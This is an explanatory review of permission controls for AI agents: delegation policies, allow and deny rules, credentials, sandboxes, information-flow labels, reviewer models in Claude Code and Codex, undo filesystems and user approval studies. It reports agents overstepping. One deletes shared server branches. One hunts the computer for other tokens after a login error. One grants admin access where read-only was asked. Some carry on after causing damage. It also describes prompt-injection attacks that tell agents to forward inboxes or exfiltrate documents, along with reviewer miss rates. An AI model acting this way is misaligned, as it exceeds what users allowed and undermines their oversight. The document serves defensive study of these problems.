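Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the credentials and checks that implement it, and E gives the effects they make possible. The function α translates those effects into the policy's vocabulary, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. In other words, the software must not make possible anything the user has not approved. If the user approved only "suggest what to delete", a mail connection that allows both searching and deleting fails this test unless something between the agent and the mailbox blocks deletions.

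Few users will want to write rules like these. Shi and colleagues provide tools that catch badly formed rules and overlapping conditions, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) still describes writing rules by hand as error-prone.

### Deciding what to delegate before building the agent

Contracts, boundaries and tool rules apply only after somebody has decided to use an agent. Arora and colleagues start earlier, when a software team is working out what a system must do. They argue that teams should review decisions about an agent's authority like any other requirement, but often bury them in prompts and tool settings.

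Their Agency Justification Record is a document that the team completes before it chooses an agent over something simpler. A task is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria:

- The team cannot fix the steps or their order in advance.
- The work depends on unstructured or ambiguous material, such as clinical notes.
- The system has to act across other systems, not just produce text.
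- Someone can check progress and notice a bad course before it causes harm.
- The team can contain the risk, for example with reversible actions or approvals.
- The team can state a measurable advantage over a simpler system, with a threshold set in advance.

Some conditions rule out using an agent, no matter how many criteria the task meets. These include a fixed workflow that already performs well enough, results that nobody can verify, and irreversible or high-stakes actions.

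Arora and colleagues work through two invented cases. A system that coordinates hospital discharges meets all six criteria, and its threshold is a reduction of at least 20% in delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes. A system that comments on code changes fails four of them: its steps are predictable, its input is structured, it only reads the code, and an agent would bring little improvement. The recommendation in the record is an ordinary program that calls a language model.

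Discharging a patient is plainly high-stakes, which ought to rule out an agent, but the hospital system seems to qualify because a clinician must sign off on every discharge. The exclusion of high-stakes tasks makes sense only if it applies to what the agent may do alone, and the record would be clearer if it included that condition.

By the same reasoning, "suggest what to delete" may not need an agent. An ordinary program could fetch the messages, have a model label each one and show the user a list with tick boxes. The mail software would then delete whatever the user ticked. The model would never have access to a deletion tool, so a misunderstanding or lost instruction could not cause it to delete anything.

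If the record does justify an agent, the team writes an Agentic Delegation Policy. It covers purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance (how the team will monitor and test the agent) and evolution (what it must recheck when the model or tools change). Authority has three tiers:

| Tier | Meaning | Hospital example | Inbox example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The agent may act without review | Read the patient's chart | Search and read messages |
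| Advisory | The agent may propose, but a person must approve | Draft discharge instructions | Delete a message |
| Prohibited | The agent may never do it, whatever the instructions | Sign discharge orders | Empty the trash permanently |

The advisory tier makes "wait for me" explicit, which the four-part boundary does not. The policy also specifies how control returns to people. The hospital agent must stop if information missing from a chart stays unavailable for two hours, and it hands the case to the clinician on call if it exceeds its time limit.

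Arora and colleagues developed both documents with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested them on real systems. The policy is written mostly in words, and the researchers list translating it into working software as an open problem.

### How existing systems turn wishes into rules

Many researchers have tried to build that translation. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems, proposed or built between 2024 and 2026, that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They started with 30 candidates and dropped nine, including some that applied the same policy to every user. For each system, they recorded how users express their limits, how the system turns those limits into internal rules and how it detects violations.

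| How users express their limits | Systems |
|---|---|
| No direct way | 5 |
| Plain language | 6 |
| Security labels, such as "private" and "public" | 3 |
| A choice of fixed options, such as "always", "once" or "never" | 5 |
| Structured rules | 2 |
| Any code they like | 1 |

One system, AC4A, offers both plain language and fixed options, so the numbers add up to 22.

Only two systems have users write structured rules, but ten use such rules internally, so most of the ten must produce them another way. Seven systems have an AI model predict the policy from the user's request or other context, and four have a model translate limits the user has stated. Two translate by a fixed procedure. Nine use the user's choices exactly as given, which removes the risk of mistranslation but leaves the work to the user. AC4A supports several of these methods.

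A model that translates a user's wishes into rules can make mistakes that no one notices. As a precaution, *VIGIL* (2026), a system that checks agents against written policies, prompts the model to mark a rule as "Unsupported" if it cannot tie the rule to the actions and terms it has been given. The user could then see which wishes had not become rules.

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in 21 systems: little effort for the user, specifications with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement, meaning that the same action under the same rules always gets the same answer. Twelve systems aimed for low effort, eleven had formal specifications and twelve had deterministic enforcement. The researchers conclude that none fully achieves all three. AC4A comes close but has no concrete formal basis, and Prudentia relies too heavily on asking the user. None of the 21 has a proof that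 its enforcement software works correctly.

The gap may be narrower than this conclusion suggests. The survey lists one system, FORGE, under all three headings, and Michael and Roesner don't explain why it falls short. They also classify Progent as a system whose users write the rules, but Progent can have a model draft them from the user's request, which takes much less effort. In both systems, the software can apply the rules perfectly and still do the wrong thing if the model has misread the request. Combining the three qualities is therefore easier than making sure the rules match what the user meant.

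#### What commercial agents offer

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Four offered fixed options and relied at least partly on approval prompts. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission attached and gave users no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings, so it could open Gmail freely.

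The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even when its "Needs approval" setting was on. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July. They had asked for a draft, and creating one is harmless, but the setting did not work as labeled. They could block the tool, but they found no way to make Claude always ask before using it.

Commercial agents did better than research systems at letting users change permissions they had already given. Only six of the 21 research systems clearly allow users to edit or revoke permissions later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others learn from the user's decisions but offer no way to prevent or undo that learning. If a user once let such a system delete a newsletter, it could treat that decision as a lasting rule.

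Most of the commercial products had settings that users could revisit, but these were not always effective. For example, once Claude Cowork had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the user could not withdraw it from that session. A new session started without the permission, but the old one stayed in the history and still had it when reopened. These findings describe the versions available in mid-2026.

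Zhou and Zhang explain that a working "revoke" button stops an agent from reading more data. But it does not erase what the agent has already copied, cancel a request that another service is already processing, or recall an email that has arrived.

### Why a complete specification is hard

An agent limited to a list of permitted actions can't take a useful action that the list omits. The two inbox rules, for example, would stop the agent from checking a calendar to see whether an invitation had expired, even though checking would have improved its suggestions. For a task that can do lasting damage, this is usually better than leaving a harmful action off a list of forbidden ones, because the user can add a missing permission but may not be able to recover a deleted message. The drawback is that the agent interrupts the user more often or is less useful.

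People also leave out rules they consider obvious. Cao and colleagues label some violations as breaches of an "implicit red line", which covers risky actions, such as changing records or contacting outsiders, that a reasonable professional would confirm first even if nobody had forbidden them. An employee asked to tidy a shared inbox would not normally delete a colleague's unread mail, so few managers would think to write a rule against it.

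Reasonable people can disagree about where to draw such a line. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the user asks an agent to send performance dates to a booking agent. The agent also sends the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer thought these additions went beyond the request, while the AI judge treated them as useful context. Writing "dates only" would settle this case, but a similar question would come up with the next request. What is appropriate can also change during a task. Zhang and colleagues include situations in which ordinary social cues make an action inappropriate even though the instruction stays the same.

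The plan can also change. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Before the agent opens the email, the only sensible rule lets it find that message. The email then asks for a summary of the user's recent mail on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs permission to read more mail and post a message. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The real task and the attack both arrive by email and require wider permissions. Progent recognises that both would expand the agent's permissions, but somebody still has to decide which expansion to approve, and Shi and colleagues accept that users will sometimes approve the wrong one.

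Zhou and Zhang offer a partial way to tell them apart. Some information, such as Alice's address in a company directory, only helps the agent choose among things it may already do. Other text, such as an instruction in a document to copy in Bob, calls for something new. The agent may use the first kind freely, but only someone with the authority to widen the grant can agree to the second. In the inbox task, a message's claim that it is safe to delete may influence the agent's suggestions, but it cannot replace the user's approval.

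They also point out that the permissions a task needs depend on the plan. An agent could sort the mail on the user's own computer or send it to an outside service for analysis. If both give good enough results, the agent should use the plan that fits the existing grant before it asks for a wider one. When nobody can tell what the task will require, Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first and deciding on the rest afterwards. The instruction "Suggest what to delete, but wait for me" follows that pattern. The user could not have written the rule for messages m17 and m42 at the start, because only the agent's search showed which messages to name.

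## Enforcing limits with rules, sandboxes and reviewer models

A rule that lets an agent delete only messages m17 and m42 has no effect until software checks the agent's tool calls against it. The check has to happen after the model proposes an action and before the harness carries it out.

### One tool call from proposal to decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a case from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a software project, some stored only on the programmer's computer and others on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked the ones that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

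Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, sets out what would happen to that command today:

1. The model returns the command as a tool call.
2. The harness compares the call with the user's rules. A "deny" rule blocks it, an "ask" rule refers it to the user and, with some exceptions, an "allow" rule lets it run.
3. If no rule matches, the harness checks whether the call only reads something or edits a file in the working folder. Most such calls run without review.
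4. The harness sends nearly everything else, including this deletion, to a reviewer model, a second AI model that decides whether the action may go ahead.
5. If the reviewer blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

New interactive sessions now start in this mode on every plan. Anthropic expects the reviewer to block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the action destructive. If the user had written a deny rule against deleting branches on the server, step 2 would have blocked the deletion without relying on a model's judgement.

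### Why a written instruction is only a request

The same user could have typed "don't delete anything on the server" into the chat. The model would probably have complied, but if it had proposed a deletion, the harness would still have run it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness. In 56 reports, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction. The researchers attribute 38 of these to the model ignoring the instruction and 28 to the instruction dropping out of its context, with some counted under both. A better model might fix the first problem but not the second.

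Developers often put such instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 of these files and estimated that only about 4% to 16% of their security rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and file paths and cannot recognise a secret inside a file. A team could add its own scanner for secrets. The two rules look alike in the file, and the developer gets no warning that only one has a built-in control.

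*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a rules file alongside a gate, a filter that blocked forbidden requests to a mock service. With the gate in place, agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps, twice despite having the rules file. All five attempts came from one agent, and the gate blocked them all. Without the gate, and with a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a scripting error, the rules file never ran without the gate in these tests, so the study can't show how well the file works alone.

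In Claude Code's auto mode, a limit stated in the chat has somewhat more force because the reviewer model also reads it and treats it as a reason to block. Enforcement still depends on a model's interpretation of text, and Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

### Allow and deny rules

Someone has to name the tools, commands or paths that a rule like Progent's covers. The rule then treats identical calls the same way every time, whatever the prompt contains. Claude Code applies deny rules even in the mode that skips permission prompts.

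Rules work best on narrow tools. A mail tool that takes a message number and moves that message to the trash has a predictable effect, so restricting the tool also restricts the effect. A command line is harder to control with rules because different commands can have the same effect, and a single command can have many effects. A routine build command, for example, may start a script that changes files all over the computer. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter checked a command's text but failed to detect what the command did. In another 77, limits on the agent's built-in file tools did not extend to its command line.

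People also write rules that are too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it runs so that the commands still reach the reviewer.

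### Narrow, short-lived credentials

A credential is a piece of data, often a string of characters called a token, that a service accepts as proof of permission. If a mail agent holds a token that only allows reading, the mail service won't delete anything for it, even if every rule in the harness fails. A token that expires after an hour also limits how long a mistake or theft can do harm.

This depends on the service offering such narrow tokens, and on someone issuing the right one for each task. It does not stop an agent from misusing the permissions the token grants. For example, an agent with permission to send mail can still send it to the wrong person.

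The protection also fails if the agent can reach a more powerful credential. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer's settings for other tokens. In Dhuri's experiment, one agent found an access token in the project and used it in all five runs that had no rules file. Dhuri had planted that token, but had also mistakenly left four companies' real access keys where every agent could read them. One agent printed them all, but none used another company's key.

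An agent that sets up access for others can grant too much of it. When asked to provide read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer model blocked the action.

Some harnesses also grant short-lived permissions. When Claude Code's reviewer approves a network address for a sandboxed command, only that command can reach it. In Codex, a user who overrules the reviewer gets one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks it again.

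### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. Codex's default sandbox lets the agent read files, edit them in chosen folders and run local commands, but gives it no network access. The sandbox limits what a command can do, regardless of how the command is worded.

Someone has to set a sandbox's limits before the work starts, and those limits can be both too strict and too permissive. In 41 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a sandbox interfered with legitimate work such as running tests, or failed to protect files inside it. When a sandbox blocks a command, the harness often offers to run it outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

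In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on 17 office tasks, such as planning a week from emails and calendars, and on 89 command-line tasks. They planted malicious instructions in the material for some office tasks and assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model writes after reading them. With nobody available to approve exceptions, the agent completed 94.1% of office runs in a sandbox that allowed everything, but every attack succeeded. The strictest sandbox stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 47.1% of office runs and 2.2% of command-line runs. With a middle setting, modelled on Claude Code's profiles, the agent completed 76.5% of office runs and 3 of 39 attacks succeeded.

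A fixed list of permitted addresses has another weakness. Opening a public web page is normally harmless, but not if the agent has put confidential text in the address. Whether to allow the request therefore depends on what the agent has already read, which an ordinary sandbox doesn't track.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control does keep track. It attaches two labels to each piece of data. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, and the integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. Anything the agent produces takes on the restrictions of everything it has read. If Ana, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

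{Ana, Ben, Cal} ∩ {Ben, Cal, Dee} = {Ben, Cal}

In the same way, combining trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted result.

Kim and colleagues built these labels into FLOWSH, a command line for agents. It allows a network request if everything the agent has read is trusted, or if the recipient may read all of it. In their example, a user asks an agent to find published work on a topic and compare it with a confidential project:

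1. The agent downloads a paper. Its context is now untrusted, but it contains nothing secret, so further web requests can go ahead.
2. The agent reads the confidential design document. Its context is now untrusted and confidential.
3. Hidden instructions in the paper tell the agent to install a program and run it on the design document. The installation would overwrite a protected folder, so FLOWSH holds that change in a temporary copy and asks the user.
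4. The program tries to send the document to the attacker. The recipient is not on the list of readers, so FLOWSH leaves the request unsent and tells the agent which address it blocked. The agent can then ask the user to approve it.

FLOWSH does not have to predict what a command will do. It monitors which files the command opens and what it tries to send.

When an ideal person answered its questions, FLOWSH asked for 1.2 approvals per completed office task. The permissive sandbox needed 6.7 when it had to ask about every action it could not guarantee to be safe. FLOWSH completed fewer runs, 88.2% compared with the sandbox's 96.1%. With nobody to ask, FLOWSH still blocked all 40 attacks but completed only 58.8% of runs. Most of the failures came from tasks that mixed untrusted and confidential data, where it completed 6 of 27 runs without an approver and 21 of 27 with one.

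The guarantee depends on correct labels. Kim and colleagues labelled public repositories of software packages as trusted, so a package that an attacker had tampered with there would also count as trusted. The labels also don't record whether the user wanted an action. Under the policy the researchers tested, a command that has read only trusted data may change any file the sandbox leaves open, so an overeager agent could still delete the wrong folder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding labels on top of least-privilege access, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs.

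Restrictions also tend to spread until they block useful work, which researchers call label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents passing labelled data to one another and measured the share of tool calls that were marked sensitive. Linking agents directly reduced the spread because fewer agents handled data meant for others. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. But even an ideal layout did not prevent the spread, so someone must sometimes be able to remove a label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes another approach, in which a separate model reads untrusted text so that the text never enters the planning model's context.

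### Reviewer models

Rules and sandboxes can't determine whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" includes the branches on the server. A reviewer model can try, but it will sometimes be wrong.

#### How Claude Code's reviewer works

Anthropic built auto mode because users were accepting 93% of permission prompts. The reviewer model receives the user's messages, the contents of CLAUDE.md and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. The harness removes the agent's own explanations, which might lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions.

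As a result, the reviewer lacks some useful facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation to protect the reviewer from planted instructions. In its tests, adding the explanations and results also made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. The reviewer caught the most when it saw only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

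The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for both:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach allowed | Synthetic data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10,000 actions by staff's agents | 52 actions | 1,000 attempts |
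| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

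#### Later figures

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, in a study. Paid testers in the same study stopped about one in seven. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer model with synthetic cases, and the model's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. These tests used different actions from the March set, so comparing their results with the March figures does not show a trend.

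Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

#### OpenAI's reviewer in Codex

Codex relies on its sandbox first. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise have stopped for a person's approval, such as reaching a blocked network address. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, so three actions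 stopped for a person instead of 720.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the reviewer | Most actions other than reading and editing files in the working folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits |
| Results of earlier tool calls | Removed | Included, in shortened form |
| Overreach caught in the company's own test | 83% of 52 real actions | 90.3% of synthetic cases |
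| After repeated denials | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

The catch rates are not comparable, because one company measured its rate on real actions and the other on synthetic ones. Codex's reviewer can check facts such as who owns a file, but hostile text in a tool result can reach the reviewer. It also never reviews what the agent does inside the sandbox, where the agent can still delete the project's own files.

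Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, in July 2026. None of the planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer, Auto-review. Without a reviewer, 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models' resistance therefore came almost entirely from the models themselves, and Auto-review made a larger measured difference than the reviewer in auto mode. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

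#### What happens when the user's request is vague

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents worked on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately incomplete requests. One request asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own.

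The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. These rates are far worse than the companies' own figures, largely because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the reviewers could hardly have enforced it. However, the reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of authorised actions, and there was no significant evidence that they could tell authorised actions from out-of-scope ones.

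The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating for example whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

A stronger reviewer model did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It reduced them for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to answer, and the harness treats a refusal as a block. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

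Some of the remaining errors came from how Codex weighs authority against risk. In one run, its reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them even though those 16 were overreach.

The added sentences were complete and correct because Yang and colleagues took them from the answer key. Users will often write worse ones, which the researchers did not test. The result is still a strong reason to write a sentence about scope before relying on a reviewer.

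### Blocking too much and blocking too little

Anthropic's two stages show what a stricter check costs. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions that need review, and 20 of them are overreach. At the error rates Anthropic measured in March, the results would be:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Needed actions blocked, out of 9,980 | 848 | 40 |
| Overreaching actions allowed, out of 20 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

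The stricter check stops about two more overreaching actions but also blocks about 808 more needed ones, or roughly 390 for each extra overreaching action it stops. If every wrongly blocked action wastes a minute, that is six and a half hours lost for each one stopped. That delay is worth accepting to save a company's customer database, but not to save a scratch file.

More generally, let *p* be the share of actions that are overreach, *H* the average harm when one gets through and *c* the cost of blocking a needed action. The expected cost per action is:

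*p* × miss rate × *H* + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate × *c*

If overreach were ten times rarer, each extra catch would come with about ten times as many blocked actions. Even with both stages, about seven in ten blocks in this example stop actions the user needed. Auto mode keeps *c* low by letting the agent look for another route instead of ending the session.

Making a reviewer stricter or more lenient only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Better information can reduce both, as the added sentences did in Yang and colleagues' test. A designer can also reduce *H* by making mistakes reversible.

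### Making mistakes reversible

Of Zhong and colleagues' reports, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting or otherwise changing files made up 44% of these cases, deletion 39% and leaked secrets 17%. Where the outcome was known, the harm was unrecoverable in 40% of cases and took substantial effort to repair in another 29%. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People are more likely to report serious losses, so these figures don't represent the typical mistake.

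Programmers already use version control, software that records successive versions of a project, but it covers only selected files. In 42% of the cases the harm reached beyond the project folder. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a filesystem that works in three ways:

- **Staging:** The agent's changes go into a separate layer. The agent sees them as if they were real, but the user's files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes.
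- **Snapshots:** YoloFS records the state of the files after every command and shows the agent what changed. The agent can go back to any earlier state.
- **Access prompts:** Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before a program opens a file in a protected place. The question names the file, which is easier to judge than a long command.

The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11. On 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS cut the average number of times the user had to step in from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with about the same success rate. The projects with hidden damage had at most 41 lines of code,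 so an unexpected deletion was easier to spot than it would be among thousands of files.

Designers can combine undo with the other mechanisms. The test system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reverses a command that its reviewer blocks and returns the reason to the agent. FLOWSH stages file changes but checks network requests before they leave, because it cannot take back what another computer has received. The same principle would suit a mail agent, which could freely move messages to a holding folder but would need approval to send or permanently delete a message.

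Undo works only if someone notices the mistake in time. In the remaining three of the 11 tasks, Claude treated the damage as a normal part of the job. In one, a script copied the project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and Claude treated this as the script's intended behavior. YoloFS still held the deletion for review, so the user could have rejected it, but only by reading the list of changes closely enough to notice it.

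## Approving each action or setting rules beforehand

However much software filters an agent's actions, people still have to write the rules and answer the prompts that a sandbox or a reviewer model passes on. Users can approve or reject each action when the agent asks, or set rules for a whole class of actions before it starts. Deciding beforehand is attractive because no half-finished task is waiting for an answer while people think about what they would never want. Wang, Li and Tian's *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that, of 21 agent systems in production, 15 ask for approval while the agent runs and 14 let people specify policies, so at least eight do both.

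### An experiment with three permission designs

Ting Yan compared the two approaches in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In August 2026, 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day. The assistant sorted their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their trip plans in the evening.

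The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it had been given, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants used one of three designs:

- **Per-action approval (34 people):** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review (44 people):** A model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreaches.
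- **Standing rules (35 people):** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, although Yan had expected them to help. Participants with per-action approval blocked about 60% of the overreaches, those with automated review 54%, and those with standing rules 40%. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the gap with per-action approval, about 1.4 more unblocked overreaches per person, remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.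 The agent completed most of the necessary actions under all three designs.

The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. But writing them took time, and the total time people spent on permissions fell only from 142 to 129 seconds on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

The protection was weak mainly because most of the rules left the decision until the agent tried to act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Almost half of them chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreaches in this group triggered prompts. Of the 148 overreaches that went ahead, participants approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

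The participants with standing rules also approved each of the seven overreaches more often than the other groups did:

| Overreach | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules, where the rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
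| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

### Why the standing rules did worse

The "never" rules stopped all 31 overreaches they covered but also blocked 11 necessary actions. In the private-information category, they would have blocked nothing necessary, because both actions there were overreach. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for that category, and 36 of the 70 attempts to read private data went ahead.

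Participants could not know that when they wrote the rule, and they had good reason to hesitate over the other categories. "Spending money" covered both the airport ride they had asked for and the lounge pass they had not, so a rule of "never" or "allow" would have applied to both. A narrower rule, such as allowing a ride up to $40, might have been easier to commit to. Progent's rules can be that specific, but Yan's participants had only the four broad categories. The experiment is therefore evidence against coarse rules with an easy "ask" option, but it did not test how well people would do with finer ones.

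The three designs also differed in several ways, including when people decided, how much each decision covered and which actions produced prompts. Ting Yan therefore compares them as whole designs and does not attribute the gap to users writing the rules. In the automated review design, the model never blocked anything, so participants still decided on every overreach. That comparison therefore provides little evidence about reviewers that block actions themselves, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode.

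The high approval rate among people who had chosen "ask" is harder to explain. If weariness with prompts were the cause, they would have said yes less often than the group asked to approve every action, because they saw fewer prompts. Selection may explain part of the result, because people who chose "never" for a category did not get those prompts, which left more permissive participants to answer them. But this selection can't explain the overall gap in protection, because that gap takes into account the overreaches that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who chose "ask" felt they had already taken a precaution. Yan did not collect participants' reasons.

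An approved action may not be overreach at all. Every participant in the rules group who was asked about calling the airport agreed, and by agreeing they arguably widened the task. Yan counts the call as overreach because the original request did not include it, so the measure mixes careless approvals with changes of mind. Some approvals do look inconsistent. In 56 cases, participants were asked to approve something they had said before the simulated day that the assistant should never do, and in 24 of these they approved it. Because no real money or messages were at stake, it is hard to tell whether they had reconsidered or stopped paying attention.

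Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much the agent does wrong without being stopped.

A product that used such rules would also need software to work out which tools spend, send, delete or read. Yan built a version in which a language model sorts tools into these categories using their names and descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule based on the model's labels missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should not have. The experiment with participants avoided these errors by fixing the categories in advance.

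### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to prompts after answering many of them. People who supervise agents are prone to it because they do two jobs at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that they must pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate, safe and appropriate. Each prompt interrupts their own work, and clicking "allow" is the quickest way to resume it.

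The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among a session's prompts. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they came after 50 or more prompts. The two figures compare different people, and the testers were working in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Even so, the early figure is more worrying, because it shows that most people missed the danger before they had much time to tire.

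Attention may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise over the same months, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

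Yu and colleagues interpret the falling number of comments as habituation, meaning that reviewers looked less closely because earlier changes had been fine. But the code may also have improved and needed fewer comments, since all four main agents in the data received updates during the year. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out.

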